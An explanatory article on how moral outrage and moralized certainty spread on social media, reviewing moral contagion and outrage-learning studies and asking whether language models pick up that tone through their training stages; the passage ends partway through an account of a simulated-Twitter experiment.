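# Moral outrage and certainty in social media text, and whether language models inherit them

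## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that write by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Companies and research groups train them on enormous collections of human writing, including social media posts. On social media, people condemn one another in public and can see how many likes and shares each post gets. Psychologists have studied this public condemnation since the 2010s. A newer question, for both psychology and computer science, is whether a chatbot answering a moral question sounds angrier or more certain because of the posts in its training data.

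Anger and sureness are different things, and an invented case helps to pull them apart. An animal shelter puts down a dog that has bitten a child, two days before a family planned to adopt him. Three people write about it online. One is furious:

> They KILLED him. Two days before he had a home!! Disgusting, heartless people. Every one of them should lose their job.

Another is calm and absolute:

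> Putting the dog down was wrong. A shelter has a duty to protect the animals in its care, and one bite does not cancel that duty. Nothing can justify the decision.

The last one hedges:

> Putting the dog down was probably wrong, since a family wanted him. But the staff may have known more about the bite than we do, and another child might have been hurt if sparing him had turned out to be a mistake.

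All of them come down on the same side. What differs is the tone.

### Outrage, certainty and tone

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, a study of Twitter, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) gave annotators a three-part definition of moral outrage. The writer is responding to something they see as violating their personal morals. They feel anger, disgust, contempt or related emotions. They also blame someone, hold someone responsible or want to punish someone. The furious post meets all three parts, theLAST of them through its call for dismissals. Somebody who writes "I cried when I read this, poor boy" also expresses a negative emotion but blames nobody, so the post doesn't count as outrage. Brady and colleagues treat outrage as one subcategory of negative sentiment, alongside others such as fear and sadness.

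Moral emotion is a broader category than outrage. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) includes any expression of feeling that reliably signals that something bears on the interests or good of society. Shame, guilt and elevation (the uplift people feel on seeing someone act well) all qualify. Sadness usually does not. In the paper's example, people grieve for a pet that dies of old age, which involves no question of right and wrong. A moral-emotional word, such as "shame" or "evil", expresses both a moral judgement and an emotion.

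These definitions cover what people write, not what they feel. Brady and colleagues note that they had no direct way to measure feelings, and someone may write a furious post while in a good mood. The restriction is convenient for work on language models, because a model's answer can contain outrage in the same sense as a tweet can, and researchers don't first have to settle whether the model feels anything.

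Moralized certainty means stating a moral judgement as settled, without hedges or any reason on the other side. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, like "probably", "may" and "might" in the last text, which also presents the shelter's side. The calm verdict expresses moralized certainty without anger. "Nothing can justify the decision" adds some emphasis, but "was wrong" would be certain enough without it, because this kind of certainty comes largely from leaving out hedges and opposing reasons.

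The nearest idea in psychology is moral conviction. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the belief that an attitude reflects one's core feelings or beliefs about right and wrong, and distinguishes it from preferences, which are matters of taste, and conventions, which hold only within a group. For example, people accept that driving on the left is wrong in the United States and acceptable in Britain. But they see their moral convictions as facts that are true everywhere, whatever the authorities rule.

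That is close in spirit to the calm verdict, but conviction is a state of mind. Researchers measure it by asking people how far their feelings on an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", which they can't do when they have only a post. Skitka and colleagues also distinguish moral conviction from certainty. A commuter can be certain that the bus is late without any moral stake in it, and a person with deep moral conviction can still hedge when writing. Moralized certainty, as a property of text, therefore needs both a moral judgement and wording that treats the matter as closed.

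The calm verdict shows certainty without anger. The hedged judgement can show anger without certainty if we add a sentence before it: "I am furious about this, and if the staff had any choice, somebody should answer for it." The text now contains the violation, the feeling and the conditional blame, but its writer is no more certain than before.

Certainty isn't always a fault. Few readers would want a "probably" in a sentence condemning someone who tortured a dog. How confident a judgement sounds is separate from whether it is right, or fair to the evidence.

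Moral tone is how much moral vocabulary, moral emotion and certainty a text shows, whatever position it takes. A defender of the shelter who writes "anyone who would put that animal in a house with kids is a monster" has the opposite opinion from the furious poster but much the same tone. Research on whether chatbots lean left or right is therefore mostly about their opinions rather than their moral tone.

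### The inheritance hypothesis

The idea that language models take their moral tone from social media sounds like a single claim. It is really a chain of four:

1. Platforms favour outraged or certain posts, so that these reach more readers and people write more of them.
2. Such posts enter the text on which developers train language models, in quantities that matter.
3. The model learns their tone as a habit, beyond the mere ability to imitate it.
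4. The habit survives the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. The best-known evidence from the platforms is moral contagion, the finding that people share a post more for each moral-emotional word it contains. This leaves open whether people also share posts more when they express certainty without emotion.

A post's popularity on a platform does not by itself make it more common in training data. A million people may see a furious post, but a plain copy of the site's text may contain it only once. Popularity affects the data only if it leads people to write more posts of that kind, or if developers prefer popular posts when they choose their data. Developers may also filter out furious posts or have no access to them.

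Even if social media posts do get into the training data, a model that trains on every register of human writing can learn where each one belongs. It would then continue a rant as a rant and an encyclopedia entry as an encyclopedia entry, and its skill at ranting would be weak evidence of how it answers a polite question about a dog.

Later training can add tone as well as remove it. If a finished assistant sounds very certain, its certainty may come from opinion columns, sermons or the people who rated its answers, and not from Twitter at all. We therefore cannot tell where its tone came from by examining the finished assistant alone.

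A chain like this becomes less likely to hold with each added link, even when every link is likely. If a reader gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Outrage and certainty need separate estimates because one may get further along the chain than the other.

### How developers train a language model

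In pretraining, the first stage of training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "people" comes after "Disgusting, heartless", the penalty is 0.69 for a model that gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 for a model that gave it 1 in 100. Training makes small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the total penalty, often over trillions of tokens, which is too much text for anyone to choose piece by piece.

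The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text and has no fixed style. If it is given the first half of an angry post, it tends to continue in the same tone.

Many developers then add a stage called mid-training. The 2026 paper *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* places it between pretraining and the task-specific stages, and lists extending a model to new domains and longer texts among its uses. A related term, continual pretraining, means further next-word training of an existing model on a new body of text. Researchers can use it to test directly how training on social media posts affects a model.

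Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The model learns the manner of these answers as well as their content, so it learns either to weigh both sides of a moral question or to deliver a verdict, depending on what the sample answers do.

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons in which people, or a model of their preferences, pick the better of two answers to the same request. In one common method, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73 per cent. The developers then train the language model towards answers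 that score high. Another method, direct preference optimization, uses no separate reward model and directly trains the language model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. With either method, if raters slightly prefer answers that sound surer, training will push the language model in that direction, even if nobody intended it.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The reward can also come from a program that checks the answer, such as the result of a sum. Nobody has such a check for the shelter's decision, so any effect of that training on moral tone would have to be a side effect.

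The order of these stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through a round of reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and describes a version of OLMo 3 that skipped supervised fine-tuning. The developers of some open models have released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage, so researchers can put the same moral question to every copy and see where the tone changes. Outsiders cannot do this when a developer releases only the final version.

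A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the finished model places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. It adds text to the model's input without changing the parameters, though later training usually teaches the model to give that text special weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for instance, describes a chain of command in which models should follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Any measurement of tone therefore reflects both the model and its instructions. A company could write "give the main considerations on each side before any verdict" in its system prompt and get the hedged judgement from a model that would otherwise have produced the calm, absolute one.

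### How researchers measure moral tone

The oldest method is to count words from a list. LIWC is a long-established word-counting program, and its page *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech that scores 5.0 per cent for positive emotion because 50 of its words are on the positive-emotion list. To find moral-emotional words, researchers have taken the words that appear on both a list of moral words and LIWC's list of emotional words. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it misses words that are not on the lists. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel cite a tweet that called gay marriage "diabolical", a word that fits their definition but was not on the lists. Counting also doesn't account for context, so "they did nothing wrong" and "they did wrong" each score one "wrong".

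A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Brady and colleagues built theirs from 26,000 tweets about five public controversies, including the confirmation hearings of the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane. Five liberals and five conservatives judged whether each of the 16,000 Kavanaugh tweets expressed outrage, to keep the program from mistaking one side's opinions for anger. A neural network then learned to reproduce the labels. Such a program can detect an angry post that contains no listed word, but it can make mistakes on text unlike its examples, such as a chatbot's tidy four-paragraph answer. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) also notes that labelled text of this kind exists almost exclusively in English.

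The newest method is to give a language model the text and a definition, and ask whether the text fits. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) did this for moralization, which it defines as invoking moral values to justify a demand. The instructions told the model to look for a moral value, a stated or implied demand, and an argument that links them. A passage that attacks a mayor for staying silent on child poverty and calls for politicians to be held accountable counts as moralization. A passage about researchers collecting data on child poverty does not, because it doesn't use a moral value to justify a demand. A model used as judge can in principle tell the two apart, but it may react to the moral words alone, or miss irony and implied demands. It may also have had the same kind of training as the model it is judging, and so treat a style they share as neutral.

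Certainty has to be measured separately from outrage, for example by counting hedges or asking a judge whether the text considers the opposing view. The calm verdict on the shelter contains at most one word from a list of moral-emotional words, "wrong", and a good outrage classifier should not flag it.

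## Why posts with moral and emotional words spread

Most of the evidence on whether moral and emotional words help posts spread comes from Twitter (now X), where users can retweet a post to their own followers and researchers can compare the wording of posts with their retweet counts. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, three subjects that divided Americans. They wanted to know whether moral language spreads because it is moral, because it is emotional, or only when it is both.

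### The original estimate

The team compared a list of moral words with a list of emotional words. The 159 words on both lists, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. Another 329, such as "duty", were only on the moral list, and 819, such as "fear", were only on the emotional list. To check the sorting, the team showed 50 people unlabelled sets of words and asked which set best combined morality and emotion. Seventy-six per cent chose the moral-emotional set.

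They then counted each kind of word in each tweet and used a regression to predict retweets. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the other measured factors stay the same. Retweet counts are awkward for this purpose, because fewer than a third of the tweets on any of the topics had been retweeted even once, while a few tweets of this kind collect thousands. The team therefore chose negative binomial regression, which suits counts with a very wide spread. In simplified form, their model was:

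log(expected retweets) = a + b₁ × moral words + b₂ × emotional words + b₃ × moral-emotional words + controls

The controls included the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet had a link, picture or video. Because the left side is a logarithm, each extra word multiplies the expected number of retweets instead of adding a fixed amount. The multiplier for a moral-emotional word is e to the power b₃, called the incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means the word doesn't change the expected number of retweets, 1.20 means 20 per cent more, and 0.90 means 10 per cent fewer.

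| Topic | Tweets | Moral words only | Emotional words only | Moral-emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

The often repeated figure of 20 per cent per word comes from the average of the last column, 1.20. The purely moral words had almost no effect. "Duty" is one of them, and it appears in the calm verdict on the shelter dog, so these results give little reason to expect that verdict to spread further than a neutral post. But a count of moral words does not measure how certain a post sounds, so the results don't settle whether it would.

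The moral-emotional words included positive ones as well as angry ones. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, which were mostly celebratory at the time, positive moral-emotional words had a ratio of 1.92 and negative ones 0.87. For climate change, negative words had a ratio of 1.31 and positive ones had no clear effect. Among particular emotions, anger was associated with more retweets for climate change and fewer for same-sex marriage, disgust made no significant difference, and sadness was associated with fewer retweets on all three topics. The 2017 result is therefore about moral emotion in general and does not show that outrage in particular spreads.

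### What a ratio per word means

If a certain kind of tweet averages 100 retweets with no moral-emotional words, then at a ratio of 1.20 per word the model predicts 120 retweets with one such word, 144 with two and 173 with three (1.20³ = 1.73). The best later estimate of the ratio is 1.13, which gives 113 retweets with one word and 144 with three (1.13³ = 1.44). The difference between the two predictions therefore grows from 7 retweets with one word to 29 with three.

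An average of 100 retweets is high. If tweets from an ordinary account average half a retweet, three moral-emotional words raise that average to about 0.87 at the higher ratio, and the most likely result for any one tweet is still no retweets. The ratio describes averages over many tweets and is a poor predictor of how often a single tweet will be shared.

The constant ratio for each added word is also an assumption of the model. At that ratio, ten such words would multiply the expected retweets by more than six, which is hard to believe. The paper *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* cites research on a "moral penalty", in which too much moral language reduces sharing. The ratio is best applied only to the first few words.

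### The test with meaningless letters

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that a regression on huge numbers of tweets could support the conclusion. They reproduced the 2017 ratios from the original team's data, then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets, two of which they had collected themselves.

They also invented a deliberately absurd rival theory, "XYZ contagion", according to which people share a tweet more for each letter X, Y or Z it contains. If the method supports this theory about as well as the serious one, its results are weak evidence for the serious one.

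| Tweets about | Tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15* | 1.08* |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91* | 1.13* |
| The Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28* | 1.12* |
| The 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01* |
| The Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 | 0.89* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant ratio, one that would be surprising if there were no relationship. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in two of the six datasets, and the letters were in four. The letters predicted sharing better than a model with only moral-emotional words in five of the six datasets, and better than the full model with all three kinds of words in two.

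Those ratios come from models without controls for variables such as followers and links. When Burton and colleagues added the controls, the Mueller ratio barely changed, but the COVID-19 ratio fell from 1.15 to 1.01 and was no longer significant. The 2017 team had reported almost identical ratios with and without controls for the original tweets, but in the reanalysis, leaving the controls out raised the ratio for gun control from 1.19 to 1.36 and lowered the one for same-sex marriage from 1.17 to a non-significant 1.08. An analyst can defend either choice, and Burton and colleagues ran dozens of such variants on their three largest datasets. Depending on the dataset and the variant, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing, less sharing or no clear difference.

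The six datasets are not equally strong evidence against moral contagion. The Brexit and Women's March datasets are so small that their margins of error include a ratio of 1.13. The election dataset contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it leaves out nearly all the difference between tweets that spread and tweets that didn't. The #MeToo dataset is stronger evidence because it is large and its ratio is below 1, meaning that tweets with more moral-emotional words were retweeted less.

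Tweet length may explain why the letter counts predicted sharing. A longer tweet has room for more moral-emotional words and for more of a common letter like Y. If people share longer tweets more, both counts will predict sharing, whatever readers think of the words. Burton and colleagues included length among the controls in their larger set of variants, but it is not among those listed for the 2017 model.

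Word lists also ignore context, so "kill" counts as moral-emotional even in a flood warning. When Burton and colleagues checked the lists against human judgements, the lists identified moral tweets well in a #MeToo collection but hardly better than chance in a collection of hate speech. Some of the variation between topics may therefore come from the word lists themselves.

Burton and colleagues wrote that moral contagion "may very well exist" but that correlations in large samples are a poor way to establish it.

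### The replication and the pooled estimate

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, answered with a preregistered replication. They fixed their analysis in advance, so they could not later pick the controls that gave the most favourable result. They analysed 849,266 messages with the original word lists and found an average ratio of 1.15. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, covered the preprint and listed its topics: Brett Kavanaugh, the border wall, the ban on transgender people in the US military, George Floyd and masks.

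Brady and colleagues also combined all the available data in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, which covered 27 studies from five independent laboratories and 4,821,006 observations. The pooled ratio was 1.13 in the version published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.20; an earlier version of the abstract gives 1.12. The 2017 estimate is at the top of that range. For a post with three moral-emotional words, the interval corresponds to about 19 to 73 per cent more sharing.

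That earlier abstract describes each message as "12% more likely to be shared" per word, which is slightly inaccurate because the ratio multiplies the expected number of shares, not the chance that a post is shared at all.

Because the word lists were an obvious weak point, Brady and colleagues also measured moral-emotional content with the language model GPT-3.5. They again found that posts with more of it spread further, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the particular 159 words in the lists.

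Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the disputed datasets in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a work in progress. They used GPT-4.1-nano to code the moral content of tweets from the three original topics and Burton's six. The ratio was significantly above 1 for seven of the nine topics. It was 1.92 for #MeToo, compared with 0.91 using the word lists, and reached 3.73 for gun control.

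These large ratios can't be compared directly with the word-list ratios, because the model judged whether a post had moral content of any kind, emotional or not, while the word-list ratios measure the effect of each additional word. The word-list figures that Cheng and colleagues give for comparison also seem to mix two measures. Those for the original topics match the 2017 ratios for purely moral words, while most of those for Burton's datasets match the ratios for moral-emotional words. GPT-4.1-nano agreed with human coders about which tweets were moral 72 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the word lists, which agreed 68 to 70 per cent of the time. The ratios therefore probably rose more because the measure changed than because it became more accurate. The reanalysis does suggest that #MeToo is a less clear counterexample than it first appeared.

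The replication and the meta-analysis address only half of the critique. They show that posts with more moral-emotional words spread further on average, across many topics and several research groups, though by less than the first study suggested. Neither shows that the words cause the spread. A larger sample makes a correlation more precise, and preregistration stops researchers from choosing among analyses after the fact, but a correlation can replicate without being causal, as the one between the letters X, Y and Z and sharing did in four datasets.

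### What the correlations leave open

Posts that contain moral-emotional words differ from other posts in many ways besides their wording. For example, a mass shooting leads people to use more of these words and to share more posts about guns in the hours that follow, and controlling for the author's follower count doesn't correct for this. A platform's ranking software may also show posts with these words to more people, which would increase retweets even if each reader were no more inclined to share.

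People also tend to follow others who resemble them. When a condemnation passes from one user to the next, it may have persuaded each of them, or they may all have held the same view beforehand. Researchers cannot tell which happened from share counts alone. The word "contagion" can therefore mislead, because the data show that the posts spread, but not that anyone adopted a feeling or moral judgement from them.

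Experiments can deal with some of this because the researcher decides who sees which wording. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants, in which moral-emotional wording made people more willing to share political messages. This is better evidence that the words themselves matter than any number of extra tweets would be. But the experiments measured what people said they would share, and saying so to a researcher carries less social risk than posting in front of colleagues and relatives. The results support the direction of the effect on real platforms, but they can't establish how much of the 13 per cent is causal.

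### Motivation, attention and design

The best-developed explanation is the MAD (motivation, attention and design) model, which Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel proposed in 2020. People want to show that they belong to their group, and sharing moral condemnation or praise is an easy way to do so. Moral and emotional content also attracts attention in a crowded feed. Platform design strengthens both tendencies through share buttons, visible like counts and software that promotes popular posts. For example, a user notices a post near the top of her feed that calls a rival party's vote "shameful" and shares it to show where she stands, which helps put it in front of others.

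The 2017 tweets give some support to the motivation part. Brady and colleagues estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, then compared retweets from the political side of the tweet's author with retweets from the other side. The ratio per moral-emotional word was 20 per cent higher on the author's own side for gun control and 34 per cent higher for climate change. For same-sex marriage the difference was smaller and not significant. People who share to signal loyalty would be expected to produce this pattern, but people may also simply agree more with their own side.

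Experiments by Brady and Van Bavel give more direct evidence about why people share these messages. Fellow partisans saw people who shared messages with moral-emotional language as more committed to their party, while members of the other party saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. Sharing such messages can therefore improve a partisan's reputation within their own party, and they may not mind looking worse to the other side. But when the researchers tried to increase sharing by briefly making people's group identity more prominent, the results were mixed. Either the manipulation was too weak or group identity matters less than the model implies.

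Even Burton and colleagues accept that laboratory work seems to support moral contagion, and they cite an experiment on how moral and emotional content captures attention. Platform design is the hardest part of the explanation to test with public data, because a retweet count reflects both what readers chose to share and what the platform chose to show them. Only the platform can easily separate the two.

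### Where the effect grows, shrinks or reverses

The effect varies around the average of 1.13, partly depending on who is posting. A study of US political leaders by Brady, Wills and others, described in PsyPost's *Study: Moral-emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in 2016*, found a larger effect for conservative leaders than for liberal ones.

How much moral-emotional words help a post spread may also depend on whether people blame a person or circumstances. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, studied 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a Chinese platform much like Twitter. They started from the psychological finding that people tend to get angry when they hold a person responsible for a harm, and to feel sympathy when they blame circumstances. If anger drives sharing, moral-emotional words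 should increase sharing more for a story about a policeman who kicked a student than for one about school admission rules.

Li and colleagues found roughly that. The ratio was 1.337 for events involving police and other front-line officials, but only 1.037 for disputes over education policy. For gender-based violence, where people blame both individuals and society, it was 0.844, so moral-emotional words went with fewer reposts, the reverse of the usual pattern. (These ratios are per word in 100 characters of text, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones from Twitter.) Using word lists, Burton and colleagues also found a ratio below 1 for a similar subject on Twitter, #MeToo. In the gender-based violence cases, though, words expressing fear still went with more reposts.

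The three groups of events differ in more than blame. Li and colleagues point out that Chinese moderation is more likely to restrict posts that could feed collective protest, and that criticism of a whole system carries more of that risk than criticism of one officer. A low ratio for education policy could therefore reflect what moderators allow as well as what readers want to share. The gender-based violence group contains only 17 events, so a few unusual ones could shift its ratio. Within the first two groups, ordinary users gained more from moral-emotional wording than verified accounts did. Li and colleagues suggest that readers expect institutions to sound neutral and trust them less when they don't.

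Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) study outrage more directly in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*. They collected 397,897 videos that seven Korean and 16 American news channels posted on YouTube in 2024. Native speakers labelled samples of the titles and thumbnails for different moral emotions, and the team trained classifiers to label the rest. One label, "other-condemning", covers criticism of other people's morality, which the team treats as moral outrage. The American labels are less reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.53 for the English-language videos and 0.75 for the Korean ones.

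| Ratio for condemnation | Views | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.73 |
| United States | 1.94 | 2.28 | 3.04 |

In both countries, the link with condemnation is stronger for likes than for views and strongest for comments, so it grows with the effort the viewer has to make. No other category, including praise, sympathy for suffering and a neutral tone, was associated with more likes or comments in either country. The ratios compare a video that the classifier rates as certain not to contain condemnation with one that it rates as certain to contain it. Park and colleagues therefore call them upper bounds, and the 3.04 is not comparable with the 1.13 per word from Twitter.

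Videos with more views usually get more comments, so dividing the ratio for comments by the ratio for views gives a rough estimate of comments per view. By this estimate, condemning videos get about 1.7 times as many comments per view in Korea and about 1.6 times as many in the United States. This suggests that the two audiences are about equally moved to comment, and that the countries differ mainly in how many people click on the videos.

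The news topic may account for part of this. The topics with the most condemnation included the political crisis around the South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol and Donald Trump's hush money trial, and either would draw comments even under a mild headline. Park and colleagues controlled for the channel, video length, month and weekday, but not for the topic. They describe their results as correlations and call for experiments.

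A post can get more engagement without winning more support for its cause. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign* describes a study of over 1.2 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Posts that expressed outrage spread further, but the researchers did not find that outrage was associated with more signatures.

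## How feedback and ranking teach people to express outrage

When people like or share a furious post, they give its author a reason to write another. An author who has learned that outrage brings approval will keep writing it, so a post's popularity can add outrage to any stored copy of the site's text.

### Learning from likes

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, a theory that psychologists developed largely from experiments on animals. (The training method for language models has the same name and a related logic.) An animal or a person expects a certain reward from an action and corrects that expectation after each result:

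new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one prediction error shifts the expectation. People then tend to choose the action they expect to bring more reward.

Suppose a woman expects 6.5 likes for a calm post and 5 for an outraged one, and her learning rate is 0.2. She tries outrage four times:

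| Outraged post | Likes she expects | Likes she gets | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 10 | +5.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 6.0 | 10 | +4.0 | 6.8 |
| Third | 6.8 | 10 | +3.2 | 7.4 |
| Fourth | 7.4 | 2 | −5.4 | 6.4 |

After the second post she expects outrage to bring more likes than calm, but after the fourth she no longer does. The calculation doesn't include her opinions or temper. If her calm posts had brought the 10 likes, she would have learned to stay calm by the same rule.

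There is good evidence that likes affect how often people post. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Lindström, Bellander and colleagues analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Those users waited about 18 per cent less time, or roughly eight hours less, before posting again when they had recently received many likes rather than few. The researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and the researchers controlled how many likes they received. People took about 11 per cent longer between posts when they received fewer likes.

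Those results concern how often people post. To study whether likes also change the tone of the posts, researchers first need a way to find outrage in millions of tweets.

### How well the outrage classifier works

In their 2021 study of outrage on Twitter, Brady and colleagues used their Digital Outrage Classifier, which they had trained on 26,000 labelled tweets. It turns each word in a tweet into a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, then processes these lists in word order with a neural network.

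The labels were fairly consistent. The ten people who judged each Kavanaugh tweet reached a group reliability of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Groups of five with mixed politics were about as consistent (0.69) as groups of five with the same politics (0.70), so liberals and conservatives seem to have mostly agreed on what counts as outrage. Trained experts labelled the other 10,000 tweets.

To test the program, the team repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the labelled tweets and checked it on the remaining fifth. It gave the right label 75 per cent of the time. About 44 per cent of the tweets contained outrage, so labelling every tweet "no outrage" would have been right about 56 per cent of the time.

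In a second test, eight experts labelled 500 tweets with a group reliability of 0.88, which fell to 0.87 when the program replaced one of them. This is limited evidence that the program labels as well as an expert, because one rater in eight has a limited effect on the group's reliability. On a simple calculation, a program that guessed at random would have lowered it only to about 0.82.

Brady and colleagues also checked that their classifier was detecting outrage rather than negative sentiment in general. They ran a standard negative-sentiment program on the same tweets, and its results correlated only weakly with the classifier's (0.11, where 1 means both rank the tweets identically and 0 means no relationship).

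The classifier gets one label in four wrong, so it is unreliable for any single tweet and for measuring the exact share of tweets that express outrage. It is better suited to tracking changes in the same person's tweets, because many of its errors will be much the same from day to day.

### From one day's likes to the next day's outrage

Brady and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users, in two groups of about 3,700 each. One group had tweeted at least once about the Kavanaugh hearings and was more politically extreme on average. The other had tweeted about the United Airlines passenger, a subject with no obvious party line.

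The team counted how many outraged tweets each user posted each day, then used a regression to predict this number from the likes and shares that the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. Some people tweet more when they get more attention, so the model also included the feedback on each user's other tweets. It also controlled for how much users tweeted, how many followers they had, whether their tweets contained links or media, and how much outrage they had expressed and been rewarded for over the past week.

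In both groups, more feedback for outrage was followed by more outrage the next day. If a user who usually got 5 likes and shares per tweet got 10 for an outraged one, the model predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. For somebody who posts two outraged tweets a day, that is an extra 0.04 to 0.06 outraged tweets.

Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect can add up over time and across a network, and that political leaders with large followings may see their feedback jump by far more than 100 per cent. Both are possible, but the 2 to 3 per cent increase is for one doubling of feedback and doesn't imply that outrage grows by that much every day. The effect was also smaller for users who had been tweeting for longer, who behave as though their α in the formula were lower. Popular accounts may be less sensitive to feedback too. Lindström and colleagues found that Instagram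 users with more followers seemed to value each extra like less.

The theory more specifically predicts that surprising feedback should matter. To test this, Brady and colleagues estimated the feedback each user expected for outrage by averaging what they had received over a week. If the average was 5 and the next day's feedback was 8, the prediction error was +3. Users in both groups expressed more outrage after better feedback than usual. Worse feedback than usual was associated with less outrage in the Kavanaugh group but had no reliable effect in the United group.

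That asymmetry may come from the site's design. Users see likes as a number, but a disappointing response is only an absence of likes, which is easier to overlook. If so, people on this kind of platform learn to express outrage more readily than they learn to stop.

When the team repeated the analysis for negative sentiment in general, the effect was smaller in the Kavanaugh group and disappeared in the United group, which suggests that people are not just learning to be more negative.

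These findings are all correlational. A scandal that runs for several days could bring a user many likes for outrage on Monday and give her more to be outraged about on Tuesday, without her learning anything from the likes. The results held when Brady and colleagues controlled for differences between days, which accounts for events that affect everyone but works less well for stories that only some users follow.

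### Learning from the people around you

People can also pick up a tone by reading other people's posts. Someone who joins a network where everyone is furious about the shelter can tell which kind of post others will approve of before getting any likes.

To look for this kind of norm learning, Brady and colleagues studied the accounts that each user followed or was followed by, more than 27 million in total. Measuring outrage in that many tweet histories would have taken too much computing, so they estimated how politically extreme each user's network was and used that as a proxy. Users in more extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the team controlled for how extreme the users themselves were. Feedback also had less effect on users in these networks.

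This may be because people in such networks have already learned the norm and have little left to learn from likes. But it is uncertain what causes what, since people who enjoy expressing outrage may choose to follow more extreme accounts. Separating these explanations requires an experiment in which researchers assign people to networks.

### Two experiments with a simulated Twitter

Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 120 liberal participants. The researchers told participants they had joined a new network and should learn what its members liked. Everyone first scrolled through 12 real tweets on subjects such as immigration and Donald Trump's first impeachment, all written from a liberal point of view. For half of the participants, nine of the 12 tweets expressed outrage, and these displayed about 250 likes each, compared with about 25 for the other three. The rest of the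 participants saw no tweets that expressed outrage.

Participants then completed 30 rounds. In each round, they chose one of two tweets on the same topic to share, one outraged and one neutral. They then saw how many likes their choice got, supposedly from earlier participants, and more likes could mean a larger cash bonus. The better-rewarded kind of tweet got a high number of likes 80 per cent of the time and a low number otherwise, so that the pattern was not immediately obvious.

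In the first experiment, all participants got more likes for expressing outrage. In the second, participants got more likes for tweets that matched the feed they had seen, whether outraged or neutral.

| | After an outraged feed | After a neutral feed |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** odds in the first round | 4.94 to 1 for outrage | 1.73 to 1 for neutral |
| Better-rewarded tweets | Outraged | Outraged |
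| Odds of choosing them, multiplied each round by | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| **Second experiment:** odds in the first round | 5.38 to 1 for outrage | 1.54 to 1 for neutral |
| Better-rewarded tweets | Outraged | Neutral |
| Odds of choosing them, multiplied each round by | 1.03 | 1.06 |

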